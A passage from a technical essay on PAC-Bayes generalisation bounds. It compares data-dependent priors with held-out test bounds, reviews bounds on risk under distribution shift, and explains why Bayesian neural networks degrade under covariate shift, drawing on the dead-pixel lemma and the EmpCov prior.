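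Neural networks behave similarly. Dziugaite and colleagues trained one network on all the data and another on only the first part, with the same random starting weights and the same order of early examples. The two networks' final weights were much closer together than those from two independent runs, which suggests that most of the randomness enters early in training. They also trained networks to minimise the bound itself. On MNIST, a fully connected network with a data-free prior had a test error of 11.6% and a bound of 30.3%. When 70% of the data was used to learn the prior, the error was 2.2% and the bound 3.1%. Roughly a third of the improvement in the bound came from the lower error and the rest from a smaller gap between the error and the bound. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the bound was about 23% for a test error of about 20%, while ordinary training of the same architecture gave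 an error of about 16%.

*Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) reports even tighter bounds of 1.5% on MNIST, for a small convolutional network with 1% test error, and 18% on CIFAR-10, for a network with 14.6% test error. In *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) tested six datasets and found that the best share of the data to use for the prior may depend on the dataset.

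In these experiments the KL divergence did not grow with the number of weights, which surprised the experimenters. Picard-Weibel and colleagues explain this with their theorem, under which the best posterior only has to shift probability mass between levels of training error, however many weights the network has. A prior centred on a larger trained network already had a lower error on the remaining data, so moving the posterior away from it brought less benefit. This explains the small divergence but not why the larger network did better on unseen data.

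### The comparison with a held-out test

The network at the centre of a data-dependent prior is trained without the second part of the data, so the engineer could skip PAC-Bayes and use that part as an ordinary test set. For a fixed model, the number of errors on fresh examples follows a binomial distribution. She can find the highest error rate that would give the observed number of errors or fewer with probability at least δ. This rate is an upper bound on the model's risk, with confidence 1 − δ. The Chernoff test bound is a simpler and slightly looser version of this calculation.

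Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared the two approaches in 14 published cases with data-dependent priors. They calculated a Chernoff-type test bound for the network at the centre of each prior, using its reported test error and the number of examples left for certification. The test bound was tighter in 13 of the 14 cases. Six of the cases appear below. Spambase, Bioresponse and Electricity are standard tabular datasets.

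| Data | PAC-Bayes bound | Test bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 14.0% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Bioresponse | 31.8% | 29.1% | 26.1% |
| Electricity | 22.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 1.55% | 1.20% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 50% of data in prior | 19.5% | 17.4% | 16.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% of data in prior | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.9% |

The differences are mostly small, but the test bound is also easier to compute and applies to a single fixed network instead of a randomised one. According to the paper, a tight PAC-Bayes bound usually needs a prior with a small variance, which keeps the posterior almost identical to the prior. The second stage of training then adds very little, and the PAC-Bayes bound is in effect a complicated test bound.

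Defenders of data-dependent priors reply that a test set takes data away from training, whereas the posterior can learn from every example. This matters most when data are scarce. In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) removed up to 98% of the data from four datasets. With at least 75% removed, the PAC-Bayes bounds were clearly tighter than the test bounds. On the smallest versions of Spambase (92 examples) and Bioresponse (75 examples), the test bounds were between 0.7 and 0.8, while the PAC-Bayes bounds were below 0.2 for Spambase and below 0.5 for Bioresponse.

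These results depend partly on how the experiment divided the data. The test set was always a tenth of the total, or nine examples in a dataset of 92. A model that made no errors on those nine would still have a test bound of 31% at the paper's confidence level. The PAC-Bayes bound used between 20% and 50% of the data for certification, or 18 to 46 examples. The authors caution that the share reserved for testing may affect their conclusions, though they saw similar results when they reserved 20%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues gave both methods the same number of certification examples in their comparison, but they included no datasets this small.

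Foong and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using samples of 30 to 60 examples. They used simple artificial tasks with one-dimensional inputs, on which they could optimise the prior, the learning algorithm and the form of the bound together. The PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with the Chernoff test bound but looser than the binomial test bound. One reason is the term ln(2√n), which remains even when the posterior equals the prior. With 30 examples it is 2.4 nats, slightly more than the 2.3 nats that a 90% confidence level adds. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in data and training methods.

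Another reply is that the two kinds of bound have different purposes. Dziugaite and colleagues agree that an engineer who only wants the tightest bound should train on most of the data and hold out a small test set. But a test bound only shows that a model generalises, while a PAC-Bayes bound relates its performance to a property of training, namely how well the early data predict the final weights. Picard-Weibel and colleagues respond that the bound is tight only if the network trained on the first part of the data already generalises, and the bound doesn't explain why it does. The experiments do show that training is stable once the network has trained on some of the data, which a test bound would not show, but they don't explain why the network reaches a good solution in the first place.

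It may also be possible to waste less of the data. In the usual method, the final bound depends on the number of examples left for certification and ignores how many examples support the prior. Seldin compares this to a leak in a pipeline, because each time a posterior becomes the next prior, the information about how reliable it was disappears. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) avoids the loss by writing the posterior's risk as

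R(Q) = [R(Q) − γR(P)] + γR(P),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The last term is a scaled-down version of the prior's risk, which the engineer bounds in the same way using earlier data. If the prior's risk is at most 10% and γ is 1/2, it contributes at most 5 points. The term in brackets is an excess loss. It can have a small variance when prior and posterior make similar errors, but the engineer needs a bound that takes advantage of this. The kl form does not, so Seldin recommends a variant that does.

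### Certifying a model through a surrogate

All these bounds apply to a model that the engineer has trained or modified for the purpose. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) instead certifies an ordinary network, the target, using a second model, the surrogate, that has a good bound of its own. The method adds the rate at which the two models disagree to the surrogate's bound, as when extending a compression bound to the original network. It estimates this rate from fresh unlabelled inputs, which must come from the training distribution.

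They tested the method on a convolutional network with 0.5% test error on MNIST and a larger network with 5.8% test error on CIFAR-10. The table gives the resulting bounds on the targets' error.

| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset of the data | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes network with a data-dependent prior | 4.8% | 28.1% |

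An earlier method for unmodified networks, which divides the input space into regions, gave bounds of 87% and 91%. The surrogate approach gives much tighter bounds, but disagreement accounts for much of each one. On CIFAR-10, the PAC-Bayes surrogate had a bound of 14.0%, and disagreement added 14 points. The surrogate's posterior was only 1.6 nats from its prior, which fits the observation that very little learning happens after the prior is fixed.

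The best surrogate was a network trained on a random subset of the data, and its guarantee is an ordinary test bound on the rest. Here too, testing on held-out data beat the more elaborate bounds. The experiments also set aside about 10,800 MNIST images and 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement. With labels for those images, the engineer could test the target directly and get limits of about 0.7% and 6.6%. The method is therefore most useful when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive. Bazinet and colleagues add that a very complex target may have no good surrogate.

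### Equal bounds for different models

Two priors that put the same mass at each level of training error allow the same best bound, even if their models behave differently outside the training data. Suppose one prior gives 1% of its mass to a classifier that identifies water birds by their shape, and another gives 1% to a classifier that identifies them by water in the background. Both classifiers have a training error of 2%, and the rest of each prior lies on models that guess at random. With 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, a posterior that puts all its weight on the classifier with 2% training error has an error bound of 4.5% under either prior.

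If the background classifier had a training error of 1.9%, its prior would give the slightly tighter bound. An engineer who compared structural priors by their bounds would then choose the prior that favours a spurious feature.

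## What happens to the bound when deployment data differ

Structural priors can tighten a PAC-Bayes bound, and it is natural to hope that they also protect a model against distribution shift. An argument connecting the two goes like this:

1. A structural prior that suits the task lowers the KL divergence between posterior and prior.
2. If the empirical risk stays the same, a lower divergence tightens the bound.
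3. A tighter bound means a lower risk in deployment.
4. Therefore, the structural prior lowers the risk in deployment.

Symmetric priors and short codes illustrate premise 1, and premise 2 follows from the formula. Premise 3 fails without an assumption about the shift, because the bound limits risk only on the training distribution. If the deployment distribution can be anything, a model that makes no errors in training may be wrong on every deployment example.

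Domain generalisation aims to produce models that work on distributions absent from the training data. In *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2025) propose GENIE, an optimiser that stops a few parameters from dominating training. They support it with a PAC-Bayes bound that centres the prior on the current weights and the posterior on the weights after one update. They derive GENIE's update rule by reducing the KL divergence between the prior and the posterior.

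GENIE's bound has the form of Catoni's 2004 bound, so it limits risk only on the distribution that produced the training data and has no term for the difference between that distribution and the deployment distribution. The prior also depends on the current weights, which depend on earlier training data, so it is valid only if the bound uses examples not yet used in training. The bound therefore can't explain why GENIE beat established optimisers on five standard domain-generalisation datasets.

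A prior that favours a spurious feature can give as tight a bound as one that matches the process behind the training data, as in the earlier water-bird example. This weakens a possible defence of premise 3, which treats a tight bound as evidence. On that defence, a low empirical risk and a low divergence suggest that the prior matches the process, and a model that captures the process might still perform well when its inputs change.

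### Shape and background

In that example, let rule A be the classifier that uses the bird's shape and rule B the one that uses the background. Suppose every water bird in the training distribution appears over water and every land bird over land, so neither rule errs. If the backgrounds are swapped in deployment, rule B misclassifies every bird, while rule A still makes no errors.

The table gives the square-root bound for 10,000 training photographs and δ = 0.05. The Gibbs posterior multiplies both rules' weights by the same factor here, so it equals the prior at any temperature.

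| Prior weight on A | Posterior | KL divergence (nats) | Bound on training risk | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | all on B | 0.69 | 2.1% | 100% |
| 0.999 | all on B | 6.9 | 2.8% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Gibbs | 0 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.999 | Gibbs | 0 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | Gibbs | 0 | 2.0% | 99.9% |

If training has selected rule B, a prior that strongly favours rule A raises the bound by less than a percentage point, even though B's deployment error is 100% whatever the prior. The bound would reach 50% only if the prior weight on B were about e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰.

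With the Gibbs posterior, moving the prior weight on A from 0.5 to 0.999 cuts the deployment error from 50% to 0.1% but does not change the bound. The prior helps only by selecting the rule. An equally strong prior on B raises the error by the same amount, and the bound is still the same. Bayesian neural networks can fail under covariate shift for a similar reason when the prior alone determines some of their weights.

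### Adding a distance between the distributions

To bound deployment risk, the engineer needs to know something about how the training and deployment distributions differ. Germain, Habrard and colleagues explain in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) that without labels from deployment, she can measure only how the inputs differ and has to make an assumption about the labels.

The simplest bound adds the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It lies between 0 and 1. A loss between 0 and 1 cannot change its average by more than this distance, so, with probability at least 1 − δ,

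R_deployment(Q) ≤ r(Q) + complexity term + TV(training, deployment).

The inequality holds for any shift, but the distance has to account for labels as well as inputs and is hard to estimate. Two samples of photographs share almost no images even when they come from the same distribution, so comparing raw frequencies would give a distance close to 1.

This distance also doesn't depend on which model the engineer uses. When all backgrounds are reversed, the distance is 1 and the bound exceeds 100% for both rules, even though rule A makes no errors. If 5% of deployment photographs have reversed backgrounds, the distance is 0.05 and the bound is about 7% for both rules. Rule B's true error is then 5%, and rule A's is still zero.

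A less pessimistic measure considers only differences that matter to the models in use. Germain and colleagues review a bound of this kind by Ben-David and others. For every model h in a class,

R_deployment(h) ≤ R_training(h) + D + μ.

D is the largest change from training to deployment in how often any two models in the class disagree. The engineer can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, though searching all pairs of neural networks is intractable. The term μ is the lowest sum of training and deployment risk that any single model in the class achieves, and computing it requires deployment labels.

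Structure can affect the shift term in this bound. If the class contains both bird rules, D is 1 because the rules never disagree in training and always disagree in deployment. If the engineer restricts the class to rule A, D and μ are both zero, and the bound correctly gives A the same risk in deployment as in training. If she restricts it to rule B, D is also zero, but μ is 1. Either restriction removes D, the part of the shift term she can see. Whether the structure suits deployment affects only μ, which she can't see.

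Another option is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the averages of smooth functions over two samples of inputs and requires no labels. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) adds the MMD to a PAC-Bayes bound. The bound assumes covariate shift, and that each model's expected loss is a sufficiently smooth function of the input.

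### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the engineer can correct for the change in inputs by weighting the training examples. The weight w(x) is the density of input x in deployment divided by its density in training. Suppose night images make up 10% of the training data and 50% of the deployment data. Each night image gets a weight of 5 and each daytime image a weight of 5/9. If a model errs on 1% of daytime images and 10% of night images, its unweighted training risk is 1.9% and its weighted risk is 5.5%, which equals its risk in deployment.

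This requires overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in deployment can also occur in training. Breitholtz and Johansson derive a bound for this case. They divide the weighted loss by the largest weight, β, so that it lies between 0 and 1, apply a standard PAC-Bayes bound, and multiply by β again:

R_deployment(Q) ≤ r_w(Q)/γ + β (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)n).

Here r_w is the weighted empirical risk, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer fixes in advance. Because β multiplies the KL divergence, a good prior tightens this bound more than it tightens the standard one. With 10,000 examples and γ = 1/2, cutting the divergence from 50 to 5 nats lowers the bound by 0.9 percentage points when β is 1 and by 90 when β is 100.

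The bound does not apply to the bird example because the training distribution never produces a reversed background. It would apply if 1% of training photographs had one and all deployment photographs still did. The reversed training photographs would then get a weight of 100 and the others a weight of zero. The training data would now distinguish the rules, because Rule B errs on the reversed photographs, and weighting would raise its training error from about 1% to about 100%. For Rule A, which has a prior weight of 1/2, the bound on deployment error would be 7.4%.

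In practice the engineer has to estimate the weights. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, train a neural network to do so and account for its errors:

R_deployment(Q) ≤ r_ŵ(Q) + bias + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2) / (2n − 1) ].

For a loss between 0 and 1, the bias is at most the average absolute error of the estimated weights, ŵ, over the training distribution. The engineer has to estimate the weights on separate data, and the weighted loss must also lie between 0 and 1. More training examples shrink the square-root term in the bound, but they shrink the bias only if they also improve the estimated weights.

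Enabe and Provasi also derive a Gibbs posterior that uses the weighted empirical risk, so it favours models with a low estimated risk in deployment. But if two models have the same loss on every training example, they also have the same weighted risk, so their relative posterior probability still depends only on the prior.

### Disagreement between models

Two bounds by Germain and colleagues use the fact that a posterior contains many models. Suppose the engineer draws two models independently from the posterior on a two-class task. Let d(Q) be the rate at which they disagree, and e(Q) the rate at which both are wrong. Then

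R(Q) = ½ d(Q) + e(Q),

because exactly one of the two models is wrong whenever they disagree. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so the engineer can do it on deployment inputs. Applying the equation to both distributions gives the disagreement bound:

R_deployment(Q) ≤ R_training(Q) + ½ |d_deployment(Q) − d_training(Q)| + |e_deployment(Q) − e_training(Q)|.

A standard PAC-Bayes bound limits the training risk. The inequality holds for any shift, but its last term requires deployment labels. The original 2013 version instead had a term that depended on the best possible posterior for deployment. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2016), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, call this dependence a major weakness because that posterior is unknown.

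When all backgrounds are reversed, a posterior split evenly between the two bird rules has a deployment risk of 50%. Disagreement rises from zero to 1/2, which contributes 25 percentage points of that risk. The hidden term contributes the other 25. If the posterior puts all its weight on rule B, disagreement is zero in both distributions and the hidden term is 1.

Disagreement reveals a shift only if the posterior still includes models that respond to it differently. A prior that concentrates the posterior lowers the visible term, even if it concentrates it on the wrong rule. When one rule has 99.9% of the weight, the visible term is 0.001 whether that rule is A or B, but the hidden term is almost zero for A and 0.998 for B.

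The 2016 paper replaces the hidden term with a density ratio:

R_deployment(Q) ≤ ½ d_deployment(Q) + β e_training(Q) + η.

β is the largest ratio of deployment density to training density over input-label pairs. Under covariate shift, it is the largest importance weight. The term η is at most the probability of deployment examples that cannot occur in training, so it can be as high as 1 when the training distribution contains no reversed backgrounds. If 1% of training photographs have reversed backgrounds, β is 100 and the bound is exact for the bird rules. It equals 0.25 + 100 × 0.0025 = 0.5 for a posterior split evenly between the rules, and 100 × 0.01 = 1 for a posterior wholly on B.

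The largest ratio can be infinite even for a mild shift, such as moving the centre of a bell curve. Germain and colleagues therefore give a family of bounds that replace it with an average. One of them multiplies the root mean square of the ratio by the square root of e_training. If a bell curve moves by 1.5 standard deviations, the root mean square is about 3.1, so with a joint error of 1% in training, the second term is 0.31 instead of infinite.

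In the finite-sample version, the KL divergence appears twice, once for estimating disagreement and once, multiplied by β, for estimating joint error. Breitholtz and Johansson note that this bound also multiplies every error by the largest weight, including errors on inputs that become rarer in deployment. Importance weighting counts those errors less.

### The worst nearby distribution

If the engineer has no deployment data at all, she can ask for a limit that holds for every distribution within some distance ε of the training distribution. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance one has to move examples to turn one distribution into the other. If moving an example by one unit changes the loss by at most L, then for every distribution D within distance ε,

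R_D(Q) ≤ r(Q) + complexity term + Lε.

The practitioner has to choose ε, the assumed limit on the size of the shift, by judgement, and nothing guarantees that the real shift stays within it. The bound also requires a loss that changes gradually, so it doesn't apply directly to classification error, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between classes. A structural prior can reduce L, the limit on how quickly the loss can change, by leading training to smoother models.

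Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *CalPro*, apply this idea to AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. CalPro estimates an interval for the error at each position in the protein. It sets the width of the intervals on a calibration set so that, for example, 90% of them contain the true error, a method called conformal prediction. For shifts within distance ε, the paper's theorem gives a coverage of at least

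0.9 − √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ] − Lε,

where n is the size of the calibration set, and L limits how fast the gap between estimated and true error can change.

The theorem needs a further condition, because coverage can fall sharply when many of these gaps lie just below the threshold. Suppose the gaps are spread evenly between 0.999 and 1, so that the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.9999. A shift that adds 0.001 to each gap then reduces coverage to zero, even though Lε is only 0.001.

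The table lists the role of the KL divergence in each bound.

| Bound | Requirement | Effect of a lower KL divergence | Not affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | the distance, including labels | smaller complexity term | the distance |
| Importance weighting, exact weights | covariate shift and overlap | smaller complexity term, with the saving multiplied by β | β |
| Importance weighting, estimated weights | covariate shift and overlap | smaller complexity term | the bias |
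| Disagreement | deployment labels for one term | smaller complexity term | the change in joint error |
| Density ratio | a limit on the ratio | smaller complexity term, with part of the saving multiplied by β | β and η |
| Worst case | a chosen radius and a gradual loss | smaller complexity term | Lε |

A prior can also change disagreement, joint error or L by leading training to a different posterior. The KL divergence does not measure whether such a change helps on deployment data.

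### How tight the bounds are

Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 of these bounds and found that none of the original papers had calculated the value of its whole bound. By their count, 22 contain a term that the engineer must either estimate using deployment labels or assume is small.

They then tested the two bounds by Germain and colleagues, along with the importance-weighting and MMD bounds, on neural networks. They built two tasks that satisfied covariate shift and overlap, and treated the importance weights as exact. One task used plain handwritten digits and digits blended with patches of photographs, mixed in different proportions in training and deployment. The other mixed two collections of chest X-rays. The largest weight was about 11 in both tasks.

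With data-free priors, all four bounds were vacuous on both tasks. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. With 60,000 examples, γ = 1/2 and a divergence of 5,000 nats, the complexity term in the importance-weighted bound is 0.17 without a shift and 1.8 when β is 11. If fitting the prior on 30% of the data reduces the divergence to 50 nats, the term falls from 1.8 to 0.03.

Data-dependent priors made some of the bounds informative in the experiments. The disagreement bound was the tightest, but Breitholtz and Johansson had used deployment labels to compute its hidden term. The importance-weighting bound was nearly as tight and did not use those labels. The MMD bound was loose early in training because of its distance term, which no choice of model could reduce. None of the bounds could be used to decide when to stop training, since their lowest values did not coincide with the lowest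 deployment error. However, they tended to be lower for architectures that performed better.

Exact importance weights are rarely available, and experiments by Enabe and Provasi indicate how hard they are to learn. In a synthetic test with one input variable, Enabe and Provasi moved the centre of a bell curve by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 standard deviations. Even with exact weights, the effective sample size of 10,000 training examples fell to about 7,800, 1,050 or 180 respectively, because a few examples received most of the total weight.

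For the smallest shift, a network trained without constraints reproduced the required averages almost perfectly, but its weights had a root mean square error of 0.127. Adding constraints reduced the error to 0.080, still above the target of 0.05 that Enabe and Provasi set in advance. If the loss can reach 1, an error of 0.080 allows a bias of up to 8 percentage points.

A separate test of the PAC-Bayes part used exact weights. The bound, which holds at all sample sizes at once, was between 0.08 and 0.12 with 100 examples and between 0.03 and 0.05 with 1,000. The true risk was about 0.02. On real tabular data, learned weights reduced the deployment error compared with unweighted training. The bound for all sample sizes held there too, but a bound for one fixed sample size fell short of its stated confidence level in one case. Its reliability across the data splits varied with the size of the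 label shift, which violates the assumption of covariate shift.

The results for forecasting are less encouraging. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) adapts the disagreement bound to time series. The table compares the measured loss after a shift, which cannot exceed 1, with two versions of the bound.

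| Forecasting task and shift | Measured loss | Bound for dependent data | Bound for independent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers, new station | 0.986 | 1.085 | 1.137 |
| Influenza, after the start of COVID-19 | 0.946 | 1.037 | 1.101 |
| Weather, trained on Miami, tested on Atlanta | 0.723 | 0.796 | 0.813 |
| Weather, trained on Miami, tested on New York | 0.844 | 0.926 | 0.950 |

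The bounds in the first two rows are vacuous. The bounds are close to the measured loss partly because they include the hidden term, which Huang and colleagues calculated afterwards from deployment labels. Their system omits this term during operation, so the value it computes is no longer guaranteed to bound the loss.

The bound can still serve as a rough warning of forecasting error. Its correlation with that error was 0.59 on the electricity data, 0.51 on influenza and 0.24 on weather. Huang and colleagues also use the bound as a regulariser when they update the forecaster. In one test on the electricity data, removing the regulariser raised the mean absolute error from 0.53 to 0.63.

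The CalPro experiments separate the benefit of structure from the bound unusually well. CalPro's "priors" are biological features, such as how disordered or flexible each part of a protein is likely to be. During training, a regulariser uses these features to keep the model from being too confident about volatile regions. The coverage theorem applies with or without them.

On proteins measured by X-ray crystallography, like the training data, coverage at the 90% level was 90.1% with the biological features and 90.2% without them. On proteins measured by cryo-electron microscopy, coverage was 86.2% with the features and 84.7% without them, compared with 75.9% for ordinary conformal prediction. The features therefore appear to help slightly under shift by changing the model, even though the guarantee does not depend on them.

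The gain of 1.5 points is small, and the results have no error bars. Shihab and colleagues also write that CalPro copes well with misleading priors, but the table that should support this has "TODO" in place of every result for shuffled, inverted and noisy priors.

### More training data do not remove the shift

If the divergence stays fixed, the complexity term tends to zero as the training sample grows, and so does the benefit of reducing it. The table uses the square-root form with δ = 0.05 and a total variation distance of 0.05.

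| Training examples | Complexity term, 50 nats | Complexity term, 5 nats | Shift term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.169 | 0.078 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

The better prior lowers the bound on deployment risk by 9 percentage points with 1,000 examples, but by 0.3 points with a million. With a million examples, the shift term makes up nearly all of the gap between training error and the bound.

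Shihab and colleagues use their bound to calculate how large the calibration set must be. Suppose the divergence is 50 nats and an engineer can accept a loss of 10 percentage points of coverage. She needs about 10,600 examples if the shift term is 5 points and about 265,000 if it is 9 points. If the shift term is 10 points or more, no calibration set is large enough.

Importance weighting with exact weights is an exception, because its shift factor multiplies the complexity term, so the factor's effect vanishes when that term does. Another exception is a shift that the structure makes harmless. For example, a change in how often each orientation appears is harmless if the model is exactly equivariant and the labels share the symmetry.

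Tightening the bound much further usually requires information about deployment. Unlabelled inputs can improve the estimated importance weights or reveal how much predictors disagree. Labels are more useful, and an engineer with enough of them to estimate the terms that depend on deployment labels can test the model directly. If a fixed model makes no errors on 300 random labelled examples from the deployment distribution, its deployment risk is below 1% with 95% confidence, regardless of the prior. This result holds until the distribution changes again.

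## Weights that the training data leave undetermined

In the shape-and-background example, two rules fit the training data equally well, so the prior determined the choice between them. In a neural network, the prior alone may likewise determine many of the weights. Researchers discovered the consequences in Bayesian neural networks, which use Bayes' rule to obtain a posterior over the weights, then average the predictions of networks drawn from it.

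Most researchers approximate this posterior with methods that need less computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) instead used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which gives exact draws from the posterior if it runs for long enough. They drew 720 versions of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, using the CIFAR-10 photographs. This took 512 specialised chips and as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. The networks' averaged prediction was more accurate than a single trained network or an ensemble of 50 on unaltered test photographs, but it was the least accurate of the methods they compared on corrupted ones.

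Later that year, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). They mainly compared Bayesian networks with networks from ordinary regularised training, which looks for the single setting of the weights with the highest posterior density. With a Gaussian prior, this is training with the usual squared-weight penalty. The Bayesian ResNet-20 was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the regularised one on unaltered photographs, but on the most heavily pixelated photographs its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the regularised network.

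### The dead-pixel lemma

The corner pixels of the MNIST digits are black in every image, so their value is always zero. Izmailov and colleagues call them dead pixels. Let w be a first-layer weight that multiplies such a pixel, and let V stand for all the other weights. The lemma has two assumptions:

- The pixel is zero in every training example.
- The prior treats w as independent of the other weights, so P(w, V) = P(w) P(V).

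The posterior given the training data D is then

P(w, V | D) = P(w) P(V | D).

The weight w affects the network's output only through its product with the pixel, and the pixel is zero on every training input. The likelihood, which is the probability that the network assigns to the training labels, therefore depends only on V. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to P(D | V) P(V) P(w). This normalises to P(V | D) P(w), so the posterior of w is the same as its prior, however many training examples there are.

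Regularisation sets w to the value where the prior density is highest. This is usually zero, so the pixel still has no effect in deployment. A network drawn from the posterior has a random w. If noise makes the pixel non-zero, the network multiplies the noise by w and passes the result to the next layer.

Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In training, x₂ is always zero and the data fix w₁ very close to 2. In deployment, an input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, but the second feature is irrelevant and the correct output is 2. The regularised model has w₂ = 0 and predicts 2. A model drawn from the posterior predicts 2 + 3w₂, which has a standard deviation of 3. If the sign of the output determines the class, the drawn model is wrong whenever w₂ is below −2/3, which happens 25% of the time.

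Averaging the outputs removes the error in this linear model because w₂ averages to zero. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the averaged prediction always equals the regularised one in Bayesian linear regression, although the uncertainty grows. However, a PAC-Bayes bound applies to the average risk of individual draws, which is 25% on this input.

Averaging has a different effect in a nonlinear network. Suppose the model passes its output through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The large positive errors remain, but the ReLU cuts off the large negative ones. The averaged output is then about 2.5 when x₂ is 3 and 5.1 when x₂ is 10, while the regularised model still predicts 2.

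The lemma extends to features that are never zero but always satisfy a linear equation. If two pixels are equal in every training image, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. Under an independent Gaussian prior with equal variances, the posterior of the difference equals its prior. In a convolutional network, the equation must hold within every patch that the first-layer filter covers.

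### Tests on corrupted and unfamiliar images

Izmailov and colleagues ran their own experiments on smaller networks because HMC takes so much computation. One network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the other had two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They trained them on the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, running HMC for 100 iterations and discarding the first ten. The table gives the accuracy of the fully connected network on MNIST. The middle row is for a common approximation that fits an independent Gaussian to each weight.

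| Method | Unaltered | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Brightness | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised network | 98.5% | 70.6% | 86.7% | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| Independent Gaussians | 97.9% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 68.9% | 47.7% |
| HMC | 98.2% | 43.2% | 82.1% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

They also tested the MNIST networks on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection. The convolutional Bayesian network was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than both the regularised network and an ensemble of ten. The fully connected networks all performed about equally. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on STL-10, a similar collection of photographs, the Bayesian network beat the single regularised network but not the ensemble.

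Two further tests support the proposed mechanism. Izmailov and colleagues sorted the directions in the input space by how much the MNIST training images vary along them. Along the directions with the least variation, the Bayesian network's sampled first-layer weights followed the prior almost exactly, while the regularised network's weights were close to zero. They then added noise along the 50 directions with the least variation. The Bayesian network lost accuracy, but the regularised one was very robust. When they added noise along the 50 directions with the most variation, the two networks were similarly robust.

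Bayesian networks did badly on both noisy and blurred CIFAR-10 images. The mechanism explains the failure on noise better, because blurring smooths an image and should add little along directions in which ordinary photographs hardly vary. In the table, the independent Gaussians beat the regularised network on bright and striped digits, which the lemma doesn't predict.

Very small training sets leave more directions undetermined, which can lower accuracy even without a distribution shift. With 50 MNIST examples, the Bayesian network was 53.4% accurate and the regularised one 66.4%. With 1,000 examples, both were about 90% accurate.

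### A prior with the covariance of the inputs

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a first-layer prior, called EmpCov, that has low variance in the directions where the training inputs hardly vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the prior on the weights into each first-layer unit is a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

αΣ + εI,

where α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. A dead pixel has zero variance, so its weight has a prior variance of only ε. The posterior of this weight still equals its prior, but random draws are now close to zero.

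EmpCov improved accuracy under most shifts for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and made both networks competitive with ensembles. It raised the accuracy of the convolutional network on MNIST from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels.

On CIFAR-10 photographs with altered contrast, however, the Bayesian network with EmpCov was still less accurate than the regularised network. For the convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov barely helped with brightness or fog and slightly reduced accuracy on striped digits. Brightening an image adds roughly the same amount to every pixel, which shifts a filter's output by that amount times the sum of the filter's weights. Izmailov and colleagues therefore designed a second prior that favours filters whose weights sum to zero. It substantially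 improved accuracy on bright and foggy digits but not on digits with Gaussian noise.

EmpCov also works poorly against spurious features that vary in the training data. In one test, ten added pixels perfectly predicted the digit in the training images but not in the test images. The fully connected Bayesian network was 90.8% accurate with a Gaussian prior but only 87.0% accurate with EmpCov, compared with 88.7% for the regularised network. The added pixels accounted for much of the variation in the training images, so EmpCov gave their weights a large variance.

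EmpCov therefore assumes that directions with little variation are also uninformative. Izmailov and colleagues give a possible counterexample of digits written on different wallpapers, where the wallpaper might vary more than the digits. Zellner's g-prior, an older method, instead gives larger weights to low-variance directions. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*, suspect that the g-prior suits data whose informative features have very different scales, while EmpCov suits images.

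### Why heavier tails did not help

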